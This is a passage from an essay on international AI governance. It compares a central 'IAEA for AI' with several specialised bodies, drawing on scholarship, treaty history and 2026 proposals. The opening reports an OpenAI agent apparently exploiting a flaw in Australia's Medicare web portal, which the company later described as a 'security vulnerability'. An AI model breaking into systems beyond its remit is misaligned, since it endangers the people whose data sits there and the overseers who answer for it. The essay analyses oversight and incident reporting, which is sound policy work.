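The harm seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles calling the impact "relatively minor". But anyone could have exploited the flaw throughout those months. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an aggregator's copy of a news report, quotes Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke as saying the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and its exploitation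 had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. If he is even roughly right, someone else had time to do much worse during the 29-day wait.

The missing function was warning countries about incidents. Nobody had a duty to tell Australia anything, and no existing international body could have required it. *Australia Imposes Strict Oversight on AI Companies after Government Hack* (in Arabic), from the Saudi newspaper Okaz, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged before the Australian parliament that companies currently decide for themselves whether to report such incidents. Both said they would welcome a law requiring them to report.

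A few existing arrangements come close. The G7's Hiroshima code asks developers to work towards reporting incidents, but it is voluntary. The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission, which has no duty to warn Australia. The incident channel that the United States and China announced in late September connects only those two governments.

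Maas and Villalobos suggest two precedents that AI scholars had overlooked, the WHO's system for declaring health emergencies and the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. The convention requires a state to promptly notify other states that its accident may affect. A similar convention for AI would have fallen short in the Medicare case because it would bind governments, and OpenAI is a company. The United States could have warned Australia only if OpenAI had told Washington first. Each country's own law would therefore also need to require companies to notify their government.

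Australia is starting with the national part. On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. One is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) on Bot Mutiny, a blog that tracks AI incidents. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) pointed out that this does not yet create a duty to report. The government plans legislation for 2027 and a regulator that could evaluate models independently and fine companies.

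A national law might have been enough in this case. A law that set a deadline and a proper contact point could have removed most of the 29 days and some of the nine. The argument for an international arrangement is that agents work across borders, and without one companies would face different definitions, deadlines and contact points in each country. Smaller governments also have less leverage over a foreign company than Australia does.

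The case partly supports the argument that form follows function. Incident warning requires a system that includes both developers and potential victims, works quickly, and keeps vulnerabilities confidential until someone fixes them. A large annual meeting is not suited to this work.

But the case also supports the objection that functions depend on one another. OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability", the kind of flaw outside researchers report every day, although the company's own agent had exploited it. Until standards include an agreed definition of an AI incident, companies can go on choosing such labels. Australia also began its own forensic investigation, with help from its signals intelligence agency, rather than simply accepting OpenAI's account. Many governments lack the staff for this kind of verification.

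### Jobs that nobody is doing

The Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI*, an online tracker, divides international AI governance into seven building blocks: red lines, safety standards, technical cooperation, emergency response, benefit sharing, compliance mechanisms and institutional arrangements. The tracker lists no existing initiatives for emergency response or compliance mechanisms. The institute campaigns for strong international rules on AI, so it has some interest in finding gaps, and the tracker is partly out of date, since it still calls the Scientific Panel "forthcoming". Still, the result is consistent with that of Ho and colleagues, who in 2023 found early work on standards but little oversight or certification.

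"No existing initiative" is a little too strong for emergency response if that includes reporting, because the EU has rules on reporting. It is accurate for a warning system open to every country, and the Medicare case suggests that the lack of one has practical consequences.

The gaps in compliance checking and incident warning probably have different explanations. Compliance checks require states to let outsiders see what they would prefer to hide, which makes them hard to negotiate in any field. Incident warning would require much less. States would have to agree on what counts as an incident, who must report it, how soon and to whom, but they could join without admitting inspectors. It may be missing partly because few people had asked for it when the main proposals were written.

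A warning system would also have limits. Maas and Villalobos raise the possibility that an international response would be too slow to counter a dangerous system already deployed. The Medicare breach seems to have taken about an hour, so no international body could have interrupted it. OpenAI did not detect it until August, so even a prompt warning could have let Services Australia close the hole only about a month sooner.

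## The case for one central body

Scholars were debating a central AI body before the founders of OpenAI asked for one. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Cihon, Maas and Kemp drew on the history of trade, environmental and security agreements. Canada and France had already proposed a smaller body, the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, in 2018, but the United States blocked it at the G7 in 2019 and the talks moved to the OECD.

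"Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?" defines centralisation as the degree to which a single global institution coordinates, oversees or regulates a set of AI issues. Trade is highly centralised, because the World Trade Organization (WTO) covers most of it, while environmental protection is fairly decentralised. One body could have full authority over computing power or military uses and none over AI in hospitals, so anyone who favours a central body has to say how much authority it would have, and over what.

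Cihon and colleagues took six considerations from research on overlapping regimes and illustrated each with past cases. They found that political power, along with efficiency and participation, favours centralisation. Slowness and brittleness count against it, as does the difficulty of combining wide membership with strict rules. Forum shopping and policy coordination could favour either approach. They chose the cases as illustrations, so the cases show that an effect can occur but not how often. They also discussed centralisation without a particular design in mind, and concluded that the outcome would depend heavily on the design.

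Their case for a central body rests on three premises:

1. States and other organisations give more weight to a body that concentrates authority than to several that share it.
2. One secretariat costs less than many, so poorer states and small organisations can afford to take part.
3. A single rule-maker avoids the contradictions that arise between separate ones.

### Weight with states

The WTO is the main evidence for the claim about power. According to Cihon and colleagues, its authority over trade became so great that it affected treaties in another field. Negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures, such as import bans, for fear of conflicting with WTO rules. Political scientists call this a chilling effect. By contrast, the Internet Governance Forum, a UN meeting that discusses many online issues, has no mandate even to consolidate principles, let alone negotiate agreements.

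The chilling effect is good evidence that a central body has power, but not that it produces good results. The environmental treaties lost import bans, one of the few ways to put pressure on countries that stay out. A central AI body founded mainly to spread access to the technology could discourage negotiators elsewhere from restricting dangerous systems, and one founded mainly for safety could discourage them from sharing useful ones.

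It is also unclear how much of the WTO's power came from centralisation. Cihon and colleagues concede that the WTO had the express support of the United States and "may have simply manifested state power in institutional form". Later events support this reading. In December 2019 the WTO was as centralised as before, but its appeals body could no longer hear new cases because the United States, its strongest member, had blocked the appointment of judges.

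The states with the most advanced weapons and cyber capabilities have broadly opposed bans on autonomous weapons and a convention on cyberwarfare. A central AI body could make better use of whatever support these states offered, but it could not create that support.

A body with this much authority would also attract lobbyists. Cihon and colleagues cite accusations of undue corporate influence at the World Health Organization during the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic, and note that a single body is easier to capture because lobbyists have only one target. But having many bodies doesn't prevent capture. A rich government or company can send people to every forum, which a small country or charity can't afford to do. Cihon and colleagues also warn that AI companies are more likely to capture a regulator if no civil society groups are there to challenge them.

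### The price of many secretariats

States have signed hundreds of environmental agreements, many of which overlap, a problem lawyers call "treaty congestion". Governments pay for travel to separate meetings and write separate reports, while the secretariats duplicate one another's work. Cihon and colleagues saw early signs of the same problem in AI, where meetings took place at the same time around the world and each organisation had to hire its own machine-learning specialists, who were in short supply.

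A central body would reduce these costs only if other bodies closed or handed over their work. The OECD would probably continue its work on AI after a new agency opened, and a poor country would then have one more set of meetings to attend. Cihon and colleagues warn that setting up the new institution could also use up scarce political attention and move discussion away from organisations with experience.

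Cost is also only one reason countries are absent, since several of the initiatives the Advisory Body counted chose their participants. The UN's Global Dialogue gave every member state a seat in 2026 without replacing any other initiative, so a universal forum can widen participation without being the only forum. The cost argument therefore supports having at least one universal body more strongly than it supports having only one.

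### Contradictory rules

The main historical evidence that separate rule-makers contradict one another is the case of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), a group of industrial chemicals. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, states agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and under the protocol they encouraged HFCs as a replacement. HFCs spare the ozone layer but are potent greenhouse gases, so the ozone regime was promoting chemicals that states had promised to cut under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change. No rule required either regime to refer the conflict to the UN Environment Programme. States resolved it only in October 2016, when they adopted the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol (Cihon and colleagues give the year as 2015), and countries have long periods to carry it out.

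But in 1987 there was no climate treaty for the Montreal Protocol to contradict. A single environmental body would have faced the same choice between an urgent threat to the ozone layer and a slower one to the climate, and could reasonably have chosen HFCs too. Separation mattered later, when the climate regime existed and the ozone regime took almost two decades to adjust. The remedy came through one of the existing treaties, without a merger. The case is decent evidence that fragmented regimes are slow to correct contradictions, but not that they are unable to.

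A delay that long would be much worse for AI. Suppose a development agency encouraged companies to publish model weights so that poorer countries could run the models themselves, while a safety agency told companies to keep the same weights secret. Even if the agencies later settled their disagreement, nobody could recall the weights already published. A central body's departments could disagree in the same way, but one director or governing board would have the authority to settle the matter before publication.

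### When the design is wrong

All three premises assume that the founders design the central body reasonably well. Cihon and colleagues think that locking in an inadequate structure could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". International organisations are hard to reform, as the International Labour Organization found in the 1990s when it tried to change its rules on participation and rulemaking. A central AI agency that failed publicly could discredit better proposals for years. One that survived but achieved little could be worse, because governments would cite it as a reason not to build anything else. If there were several bodies, all of them would have to fail at once to do comparable damage.

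They suggest building revision into the design through periodic renegotiation, modules that states can add later, or sunset clauses, under which an arrangement expires unless its members renew it. José Jaime Villalobos and Maas later recommended a framework convention, a treaty in which states first accept broad duties and then negotiate detailed protocols. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) report in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that Villalobos and Maas would list the protocols and set negotiating deadlines at the start, because a framework can otherwise remain too broad. These devices reduce the risk of lock-in but give reluctant states a way out. A government that dislikes inspections could decline to renew the arrangement or to sign the protocol that provides for them.

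In 2020 Cihon and colleagues thought a well-designed central body covering a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but they did not recommend creating one immediately. They advised governments to monitor whether the existing bodies were filling the gaps. Verification and control over computing power, the functions with the strongest case for joining in the previous section, form such a set and are roughly what people have in mind when they ask for an "IAEA for AI".

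### What the IAEA does, and for whom

The OpenAI founders' 2023 proposal, as The Decoder summarised it, called for the agency, coordination among the leading developers, and research into making superintelligence safe. The founders thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would exceed expert skill in most fields and produce as much as one of the largest corporations. They considered superintelligence inevitable because its benefits were enormous, costs were falling and many organisations were working on it. They said that stopping it would require something like a "global surveillance regime", and that even this might not work.

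If falling costs and many developers would defeat a ban, they could also defeat inspections by the founders' own agency. The founders proposed exempting projects below a threshold, which works only while dangerous projects remain large and few.

The IAEA has overseen civilian nuclear activity since 1957, and the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) expanded its mandate. Under that treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material and the sites that hold it. Inspectors measure the material, seal containers, install cameras and compare what they find with the state's records, mostly to check whether any material is missing. The agency treats a shortfall of eight kilograms of plutonium as serious because that is roughly enough to make a bomb.

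States accept this because they get something in return. The NPT promises them access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the IAEA helps its members use it in power generation, medicine and farming. The five states the treaty recognises as nuclear powers also promised to pursue disarmament. An AI agency could offer chips or access to advanced models, but these would be worth less to states than reactor technology was in 1968. Governments can already buy AI services from companies or download many models for free, and in most countries the best systems belong to companies, which the government would first have to compel or pay to share them.

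India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and later tested nuclear weapons. Joining the treaty doesn't guarantee that inspectors get access. In September 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that his inspectors had done no field verification in Iran for more than six months, apart from one inspection at the Bushehr power plant in June. Folha de Pernambuco's *AIEA estima que capacidade de energia nuclear pode mais que triplicar* (2026), a Brazilian report, quotes him as calling the lack of access to declared material a matter of serious concern. The agency can report a breach to the UN Security Council, but it cannot force a state to admit inspectors.

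The largest difference for AI is who submits to inspection. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France do not have to open their nuclear weapons programmes to the IAEA. The United States and China are also the leading AI developers, so an AI agency that copied the nuclear system would exempt the countries that matter most. It would need to begin with those two, and the IAEA is not a precedent for that.

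### From plutonium to model weights

Inspectors would also have to examine something different. The table compares fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium that can sustain a nuclear explosion, with three ingredients of advanced AI. The entries are rough judgments.

| | Can inspectors count it? | How does it spread? | What separates dangerous from harmless? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | yes, by weight | slowly, and a theft leaves a shortfall | quantity and level of enrichment |
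| AI chips | yes, if sellers and owners report them | through a supply chain that a few firms dominate | what the owner runs on them |
| Model weights | only the copies they know about | by copying, which leaves the original in place | tests of the model, which can miss things |
| Training methods | no | through papers, shared code and staff who change jobs | no agreed measure |

Chips are the closest match. Scholefield and colleagues quote a description of computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable" and review several ways to track it. Chip makers could report their sales, and cloud companies could report large customers. Governments could use satellites, infrared cameras or electricity data to look for data centres. Some researchers also want manufacturers to build identifiers into chips so that a registry can track them, but this needs more research, and owners might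 have to replace or modify existing chips.

Counting chips is not enough, because they have many harmless uses. Most proposals therefore set a threshold for the computing power used in training, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP (basic steps of arithmetic). Scholefield and colleagues found proposed thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ to identify models that pose systemic risk.

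A threshold would also need regular revision, since better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing. Some researchers want revisions every couple of months, and one draft treaty provides for a meeting at least once a year. The IAEA does not have this problem, because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes very little.

The analogy is weakest for model weights. A thief can copy them and leave the originals in place, so comparing records with stock wouldn't reveal the theft. Inspectors could check how well a company protects its weights, and Scholefield and colleagues think such security audits are feasible now because other high-risk industries already use them. But inspectors couldn't tell from the company's servers whether someone else already had a copy.

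Even with full access to a model, an inspector would have trouble reaching a verdict. Luca Righetti argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model may answer biology questions well without being able to help a novice build a weapon. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. At present, an AI inspector could report only a judgment, which an accused state would find easier to dispute than the quantity a nuclear inspector can report.

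The comparison with the IAEA works fairly well for large data centres but badly for copied models. An international agency could plausibly monitor the biggest training runs, but it would have much more trouble controlling what happens to the models afterwards.

### The calls of 2026

Sam Altman renewed the proposal at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Couple of years away from superintelligence*, he said that the world might need "something like the IAEA" to coordinate AI internationally, and that it should be able to respond rapidly to changing circumstances. Such speed would be difficult because states usually set up and reform these organisations slowly. He also warned that centralising the technology in one company or country "could lead to ruin", which is consistent with his proposal because he wanted a central overseer and several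 developers.

In September, at the UN, Finland and Norway launched a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. Its supporters asked UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" to set standards, enable verification and convene states when models crossed capability thresholds. This institution would be weaker than the founders' agency, because it would convene states rather than restrict deployments itself. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) lists leaders or officials from eighteen other countries as endorsers, including Germany, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, along with the president of the European Commission. Neither the United States nor China is on that list. Guterres welcomed the call the same day, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control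 frontier AI models* (2026).

In October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked for a body with a narrower remit. Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), relaying Reuters, reports that the body would set standards for containing AI systems capable of cyberattacks and keep a registry of serious security incidents. The signatories argued that voluntary commitments were not enough, and wanted developers to keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first. A registry would partly fill the gap that the Medicare breach exposed, though only for a particular kind of system. The body would have a great deal of authority over a few issues, which Cihon and colleagues' definition allows.

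Guterres was still pressing the matter in November, shortly before the end of his term. Myportal.gr's *UN Appeal for a Mechanism to Limit AI Risks* (2026, in Greek) reports that he asked states at a conference in the Caribbean to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he told the Security Council on 24 November that the framework should have "credible and independent oversight". He also wanted common ways to evaluate and verify risks. He did not name an agency to do this, and either a single organisation or a network of national institutes could meet his description.

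Some people also used the nuclear comparison without wanting an agency. Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat who was a candidate to succeed Guterres, said in September that states should regulate AI as they do nuclear weapons. According to *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), published by the Lithuanian outlet Lrytas, she put her hopes in an agreement between the United States and China.

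OpenAI's own position became less clear. On 21 September it called for a US-led coalition on AI safety, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (2026). In October, the news outlet The Information reported that Altman had described three possible futures at a staff meeting: a body like the IAEA, a merger of the leading laboratories into a joint organisation similar to CERN, or a single company powerful enough to stop its competitors. Correio do Estado's *Sam Altman alerta para um possível final "terrível"* (2026) reports that he called the last one terrible and seemed to favour the international body. But he also told staff that OpenAI must not fall behind, according to Huxiu's *Altman's Internal Remarks Revealed* (2026, in Chinese). These are second-hand accounts of a private meeting, so the exact wording is uncertain.

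On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. They suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a shared measure. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In 2023 they had proposed that an international authority with powers of inspection do the checking. They may still want one, but the new proposal does not include it.

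### Who rejects an IAEA for AI

Grossi, who runs the IAEA, is among the doubters. In July 2026, when he too was a candidate for Secretary-General, he said that "the diffuse way in which models are developed" made an IAEA for AI difficult. Legit.ng's *UN Secretary-General Race* reports that he preferred a collaborative platform where participants would jointly define rules of behaviour without stifling innovation. His experience gives the objection some weight, but as a candidate he also had reasons not to threaten the major powers with inspections, since any permanent member of the Security Council could veto him.

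His objection is strong against an agency that would oversee AI in general, but weaker against one that would monitor only the largest training runs. Many companies and universities adapt and use models, and no agency could visit them all. Training the most capable models from scratch requires huge numbers of chips, so it happens in far fewer places.

In Lenta.ru's *Possibility of an IAEA Analogue for AI Assessed* (2026, in Russian), Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, calls verification technically almost impossible. He argues that states may keep advanced work secret, and that the technology has many users, often has both civilian and military uses, and spreads quickly into other systems. Secrecy is the most serious of these problems, since a government could hide a military project in a data centre that looks like any other. However, he was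 responding to calls for a comprehensive ban. An agreement that only required states to disclose very large training runs would need much less checking.

Others think a central body is unnecessary, whether or not it could work. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters in October that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with risks from rogue AI systems. In September, President Trump called the idea that AI might destroy humanity "a HOAX", according to *UN chief urges global AI cooperation*, an Associated Press report published by Boston 25 News. Better verification technology would answer Kozyulin's objection but not Trump's. An agency without the United States would have no authority over many of the projects its founders wanted it to inspect.

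### Certifying countries

Proposals differ widely in how much authority they would centralise. Among the most centralised is Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's, which would allow only a multinational consortium to train models above 10²⁴ FLOP. Tolga Bilge would have a joint international laboratory develop the most powerful models and would ban all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a level that companies have probably already exceeded. Two other designs would leave development to companies and centralise much less power.

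Robert Trager and co-authors proposed an International AI Organisation in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). As Scholefield and colleagues describe it, the organisation would set standards and certify countries, rather than companies, for meeting them. Each country would write its own rules, which could include licences for firms that train models above 10²⁴ FLOP. Cloud companies could then refuse to serve unlicensed firms. To obtain and keep its certificate, a country would also have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries.

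The organisation would thus need authority to write standards and to grant, refuse or withdraw certificates. The penalty would be exclusion from certified markets, so the organisation would not need to fine anyone or shut down a data centre. Trager and co-authors thought that states could create it without a treaty, and that it could be part of the UN, a separate intergovernmental body or a non-governmental organisation. They chose to enforce the standards through trade partly because a 2022 review found that treaties had worked better when they concerned trade or finance and included enforcement.

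The design avoids the most intrusive part of the IAEA model, but it still depends on the largest markets joining. If the United States and China both joined, few other countries could easily stay out. If neither did, the certified countries would mostly be cutting themselves off from the best AI products. If only one joined, the certificate could become a mark of membership in a trading bloc. The organisation would also have to be willing to refuse certificates to its most powerful members.

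WTO rules could be another obstacle. A basic WTO principle is that members must treat each other equally in trade, and a ban on AI products from uncertified countries would treat them unequally. Supporters would need to rely on an exception, such as the one for national security, or persuade WTO members to accept the scheme. The chilling effect that Cihon and colleagues cite as evidence for central authority could therefore discourage states from adopting this design.

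### A treaty that could halt training

Scholefield and colleagues proposed a conditional AI safety treaty in March 2025. States would agree to a computing-power threshold that national AI safety institutes would set and revise. Developers whose models exceed it would have to submit them to the institutes for testing at intervals during training, with access to the models' inner workings as well as their answers. Developers might also have to argue, with evidence, that the risk is below a fixed level. Accredited private auditors would check each developer's security and management, and cloud companies would identify their customers and report how much computing power each one uses.

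If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the states in the treaty would have to ensure that development paused. Otherwise it could continue. The rules would ideally apply to military as well as civilian projects. Unlike Bilge's plan, the treaty would not exempt an international laboratory. Governments would verify compliance by following chip shipments through customs and financial records, monitoring data centres remotely, and allowing inspections. Scholefield and colleagues think an international institution might conduct the inspections to reduce suspicion between states.

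This design would centralise one decision, whether a model is too dangerous to develop further, and give it to a network of institutes. States would enforce it. The central power would be narrower than certification but much stronger, because a finding could stop a company's most valuable project. That finding would rely on the same immature tests that make it hard for any inspector to reach a verdict. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge this, and recommend safety cases and company audits partly because model tests are not enough by themselves.

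They also accept that the treaty would need both the United States and China to be effective. This is a problem for the network, because institutes may be able to do the most sensitive tests only on models developed in their own countries, where they have the access and security clearances. The others would have to recognise the results, so the United States would have to trust a Chinese institute's tests of Chinese models, and China an American institute's tests of American models. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote, China had no official national institute, although researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work.

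## The case for several specialised bodies

Supporters of several specialised bodies say that a single universal organisation takes years to set up, adapts badly once it exists, and has to weaken its rules to keep every state's support. They also say that a field with many bodies can try several approaches at once and drop the ones that fail. Political scientists call such a field polycentric because several centres make their own decisions on related problems and adjust to one another without a higher authority. Every regime complex fits that description, but people who use the word "polycentric" usually mean, more optimistically, that the separate efforts can add up to effective governance.

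### Eight months or ninety-one

Cihon and colleagues use two rounds of trade talks to illustrate how slow large bodies are. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. In the Uruguay Round, which opened in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut.

The number of parties explains part of the gap. Each party may have something to settle with every other, and n parties form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. So 19 countries form 171 pairs and 125 countries form 7,750, about 45 times as many. The talks took only about 11 times as long, presumably because governments bargain in blocs and small traders tend to accept what the large ones have settled.

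The agenda probably explains much of the remaining difference between the two rounds. The 1947 round dealt mainly with tariffs on goods, while the Uruguay Round also covered farm subsidies, services and intellectual property, and created the WTO. Two cases are too few to separate the effect of more parties from the effect of more subjects.

Climate treaties are a slightly better test, because largely the same states negotiated the two main ones. The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and, by Cihon and colleagues' count, another eight to enter into force. States adopted the Paris Agreement in December 2015 after about four years of talks, and it entered into force within eleven months. Kyoto set binding targets for developed countries and could not take effect until countries responsible for 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions had ratified it. After the United States refused,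 the treaty had to wait for Russia to ratify. Paris let each government choose its own target. A treaty's demands, and which states they apply to, seem to matter at least as much as how many states negotiate it.

A universal body with light duties can therefore form fairly fast, while strict rules may take even a small group years. The EU has only 27 members and permanent lawmaking institutions, yet it took about three years to pass its AI Act. Cihon and colleagues also expect long negotiations over AI because a few states have much more at stake than the rest, and because companies know more than governments. A club of advanced countries would reduce the differences in stakes, but companies would still know more than governments.

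Delay also does more harm when the technology moves quickly. LaForge, Slaughter and colleagues, in *Complexity and the Global Governance of AI*, call this a timescale mismatch, and note that the computing power used to train AI systems has roughly doubled every six months since 2010. At that rate it would grow about two and a half times during an eight-month negotiation and more than 30,000-fold during one as long as the Uruguay Round. Computing power is not the same as capability, and the rate may change. Still, negotiators who spent seven years on a text would be writing about systems that nobody used any more.

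### Changing course

Cihon and colleagues also call centralised institutions brittle, because the features that keep them stable make it hard for them to respond to problems outside their original mission. The IAEA faced such a shock after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors discovered that Iraq had run an undeclared nuclear weapons programme. The agency did adapt, but its board took until 1997 to approve stronger inspection rules, the Additional Protocol, and each state could still choose whether to accept them. Over six years, the trend that LaForge and colleagues describe would multiply training computation about 4,000 times.

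Small bodies are easier to create, merge and close. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, a Brookings Institution paper, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) describe duplicated efforts as "natural experiments" in which some succeed, some merely survive and some fail. GPAI is a reasonable example. It opened in 2020 with 15 members and later almost doubled in size, but in *Global AI governance*, Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) judged that it had made little progress towards agreeing on meaningful initiatives. In 2024 it merged into a partnership with the OECD that has 44 member governments, and nobody had to amend a treaty.

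Institutional experiments are useful only if someone can compare the results and the failures do little harm. GPAI's failure did little harm because its job was to bring experts together. A body that tried to control dangerous models and failed would do much more harm, partly in countries that had no say in the experiment. The case for experimenting is therefore good for standards, research and training, but much weaker for verification.

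The need to adapt does not rule out a single organisation either. LaForge and colleagues want AI governance to scale up quickly after surprises, but they also want it to have authority unimpeded by national borders, which a loose collection of bodies would lack. They see promise in a proposal for a global AI observatory made up of regional offices, which could still be a single body.

### Fewer states or weaker rules

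Every international agreement involves a trade-off between breadth, the number of states that take part, and depth, how much it demands of them. Cihon and colleagues think the trade-off is especially awkward for a central body, whose main attraction is that it would have both wide membership and real power. They expect it would have to give up one.

Their example is the Paris Agreement. Negotiators wanted the United States to join but expected the US Senate to reject a treaty with binding targets. They settled on pledge and review, a system with few legal obligations in which each state sets its own target and reports on its progress. This allowed the American president to join on his own authority. The United States has since left the agreement twice, but the weaker terms still apply to the other parties.

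The Kyoto Protocol had the opposite problem. Its targets were binding, but they did not apply to China or other developing countries, the United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew. The targets were of limited use with so many large emitters outside them.

The "critical mass" approach is meant to avoid both outcomes. A group of states large enough to make the rules work adopts them first, and others join later. Governments can also divide a subject among several treaties. Cihon and colleagues describe a proposal for military AI with separate treaties on testing standards for autonomous weapons, on liability, and on limits to their use, so that a major power could ratify one and refuse another. They also mention a US-led climate partnership in the Asia-Pacific region, which won non-binding commitments from countries that the Kyoto Protocol did not bind. Some scholars credit it with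 getting around a deadlock at the UN.

A central body could use the same method. The WTO's agreement on government procurement, for example, binds only the members that sign it. The trade-off is therefore a strong argument against making every member accept every rule, but a weaker one against putting the rules in one organisation.

### An example with invented numbers

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much the choice between one body and several depends on assumptions. Suppose the value of an arrangement equals the share of the world's frontier computing power it covers, multiplied by the strictness of its rules, on a scale from 0 (no rules) to 1 (rules that would make every covered project safe).

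In a hypothetical example, the United States has 60% of the world's computing power, China has 20%, a group of American allies has 10%, and everyone else has 10%. A universal body would cover all of it but could agree only on rules with a strictness of 0.2. A club of the United States and its allies would cover 70% and could agree on a strictness of 0.5. A pact between the United States and China would cover 80% and could agree on a strictness of 0.4.

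- universal body: 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.20
- club of allies: 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35
- two-power pact: 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32

The club comes first, but only just. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Invented assumption | Universal body | Club of allies | Two-power pact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 0.20 | **0.35** | 0.32 |
| China's share rises to 40%, while the US falls to 45% and its allies to 5% | 0.20 | 0.25 | **0.34** |
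| The two powers accept rules of 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.35 | **0.40** |
| All states accept rules of 0.4 | **0.40** | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| The United States joins nothing | **0.08** | 0.05 | 0 |

With the starting shares, the pact achieves more than the club if its strictness rises slightly, from 0.4 to above about 0.44. The universal body's strictness must exceed 0.35, nearly double its starting value, to do the same. If the United States joins none of them, the universal body achieves the most, but no arrangement achieves much.

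Multiplication also assumes that weak rules for everyone are worth as much as strict rules for some. That is plausible for harms that add up across many projects, such as fraud. It is not a good assumption if one careless project could cause a catastrophe, because then the least regulated project matters most. The club leaves 30% of the computing power without any rules and the pact leaves 20%, while the universal body holds everyone to rules of at least 0.2. But very weak rules may do nothing. If rules below 0.3 cannot stop a dangerous training run, the universal body's score for that danger is zero.

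Someone who prefers a club of countries on safety grounds has to believe either that each project adds to the total danger or that the countries outside the club are too far behind to be dangerous, which is hard to believe if the club leaves out China.

### Strengthening what exists

Three groups of authors think governments should accept that there will be many bodies and make them work better. Klein and Patrick give three reasons in their March 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. Several bodies can divide the work, and governments can choose the members to suit the issue, so that each body's form follows its function. Governments can also begin with non-binding texts, which organisations can gradually build into their work, instead of waiting years for a treaty.

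Klein and Patrick admit that several bodies with no coordinator may leave gaps and duplicate work, and that a government that dislikes one body can set up a rival. They cite cyberspace as a warning, because disagreement among the major powers has left its governance extremely fragmented.

That example is also the best argument against them, because the same powers disagree about AI and think they have more to gain from winning. Choosing members to suit the issue also works badly when the state that matters most declines to join. The non-binding texts they place their hopes in have a mixed record too. Roberts and colleagues report that fewer than a quarter of the states that adopted UNESCO's 2021 recommendation had worked with the organisation to put its policy tools into practice, and that the others faced no consequences.

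Kerry and colleagues see the large number of AI forums as an advantage. They compare AI governance to the internet, a "network of networks" with no central governing body, where traffic can take another route if one path fails. They show how ideas have moved between forums. The G7 took up AI in 2016 and passed the work to the OECD, which wrote the principles that the G20 then copied. The Hiroshima code also went through the OECD, and 49 governments outside the G7 had joined a group of supporters by early 2025. They argue that a larger or more centralised structure would risk delays from bureaucracy and geopolitical tension.

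The internet comparison has an important limit, because a regulator with weaker rules cannot replace a stricter one the way one working cable can replace another. Kerry and colleagues themselves point out that engineers had to add security to the internet later, and that its networks spread harmful information. Redundancy also requires parts that can fail separately, and several bodies that depend on the same government or company can all fail together.

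Kerry and colleagues also disclose that Meta and Microsoft donate to Brookings, and that Facebook, Google and Microsoft are donor members of the Centre for European Policy Studies, where one of them works. Both institutes say that donors do not influence their findings. The disclosure is relevant because large AI companies have reasons to prefer a field without a strong regulator, but it does not refute the argument.

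Roberts and colleagues are more critical of the existing institutions, which they call a weak regime complex because some build on each other's work but most work alone. They treat new institutions as a secondary priority and mainly want governments to align targets, share information, form partnerships between institutions and set up ways to resolve conflicts. For economic and social questions, they suggest the OECD as a stopgap source of expertise. Many states would see the OECD as a European club, so the G20 could commission the work.

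Roberts and colleagues take climate policy as their precedent. After the 2009 Copenhagen summit failed to produce a strong global agreement, governments put more effort into action by cities, companies and individual states, with the IPCC supplying common evidence. Roberts and colleagues accept that AI involves sharper rivalry and deeper disagreements about values than climate does, and that actors in such a system can break their promises, as some governments and companies have done on climate.

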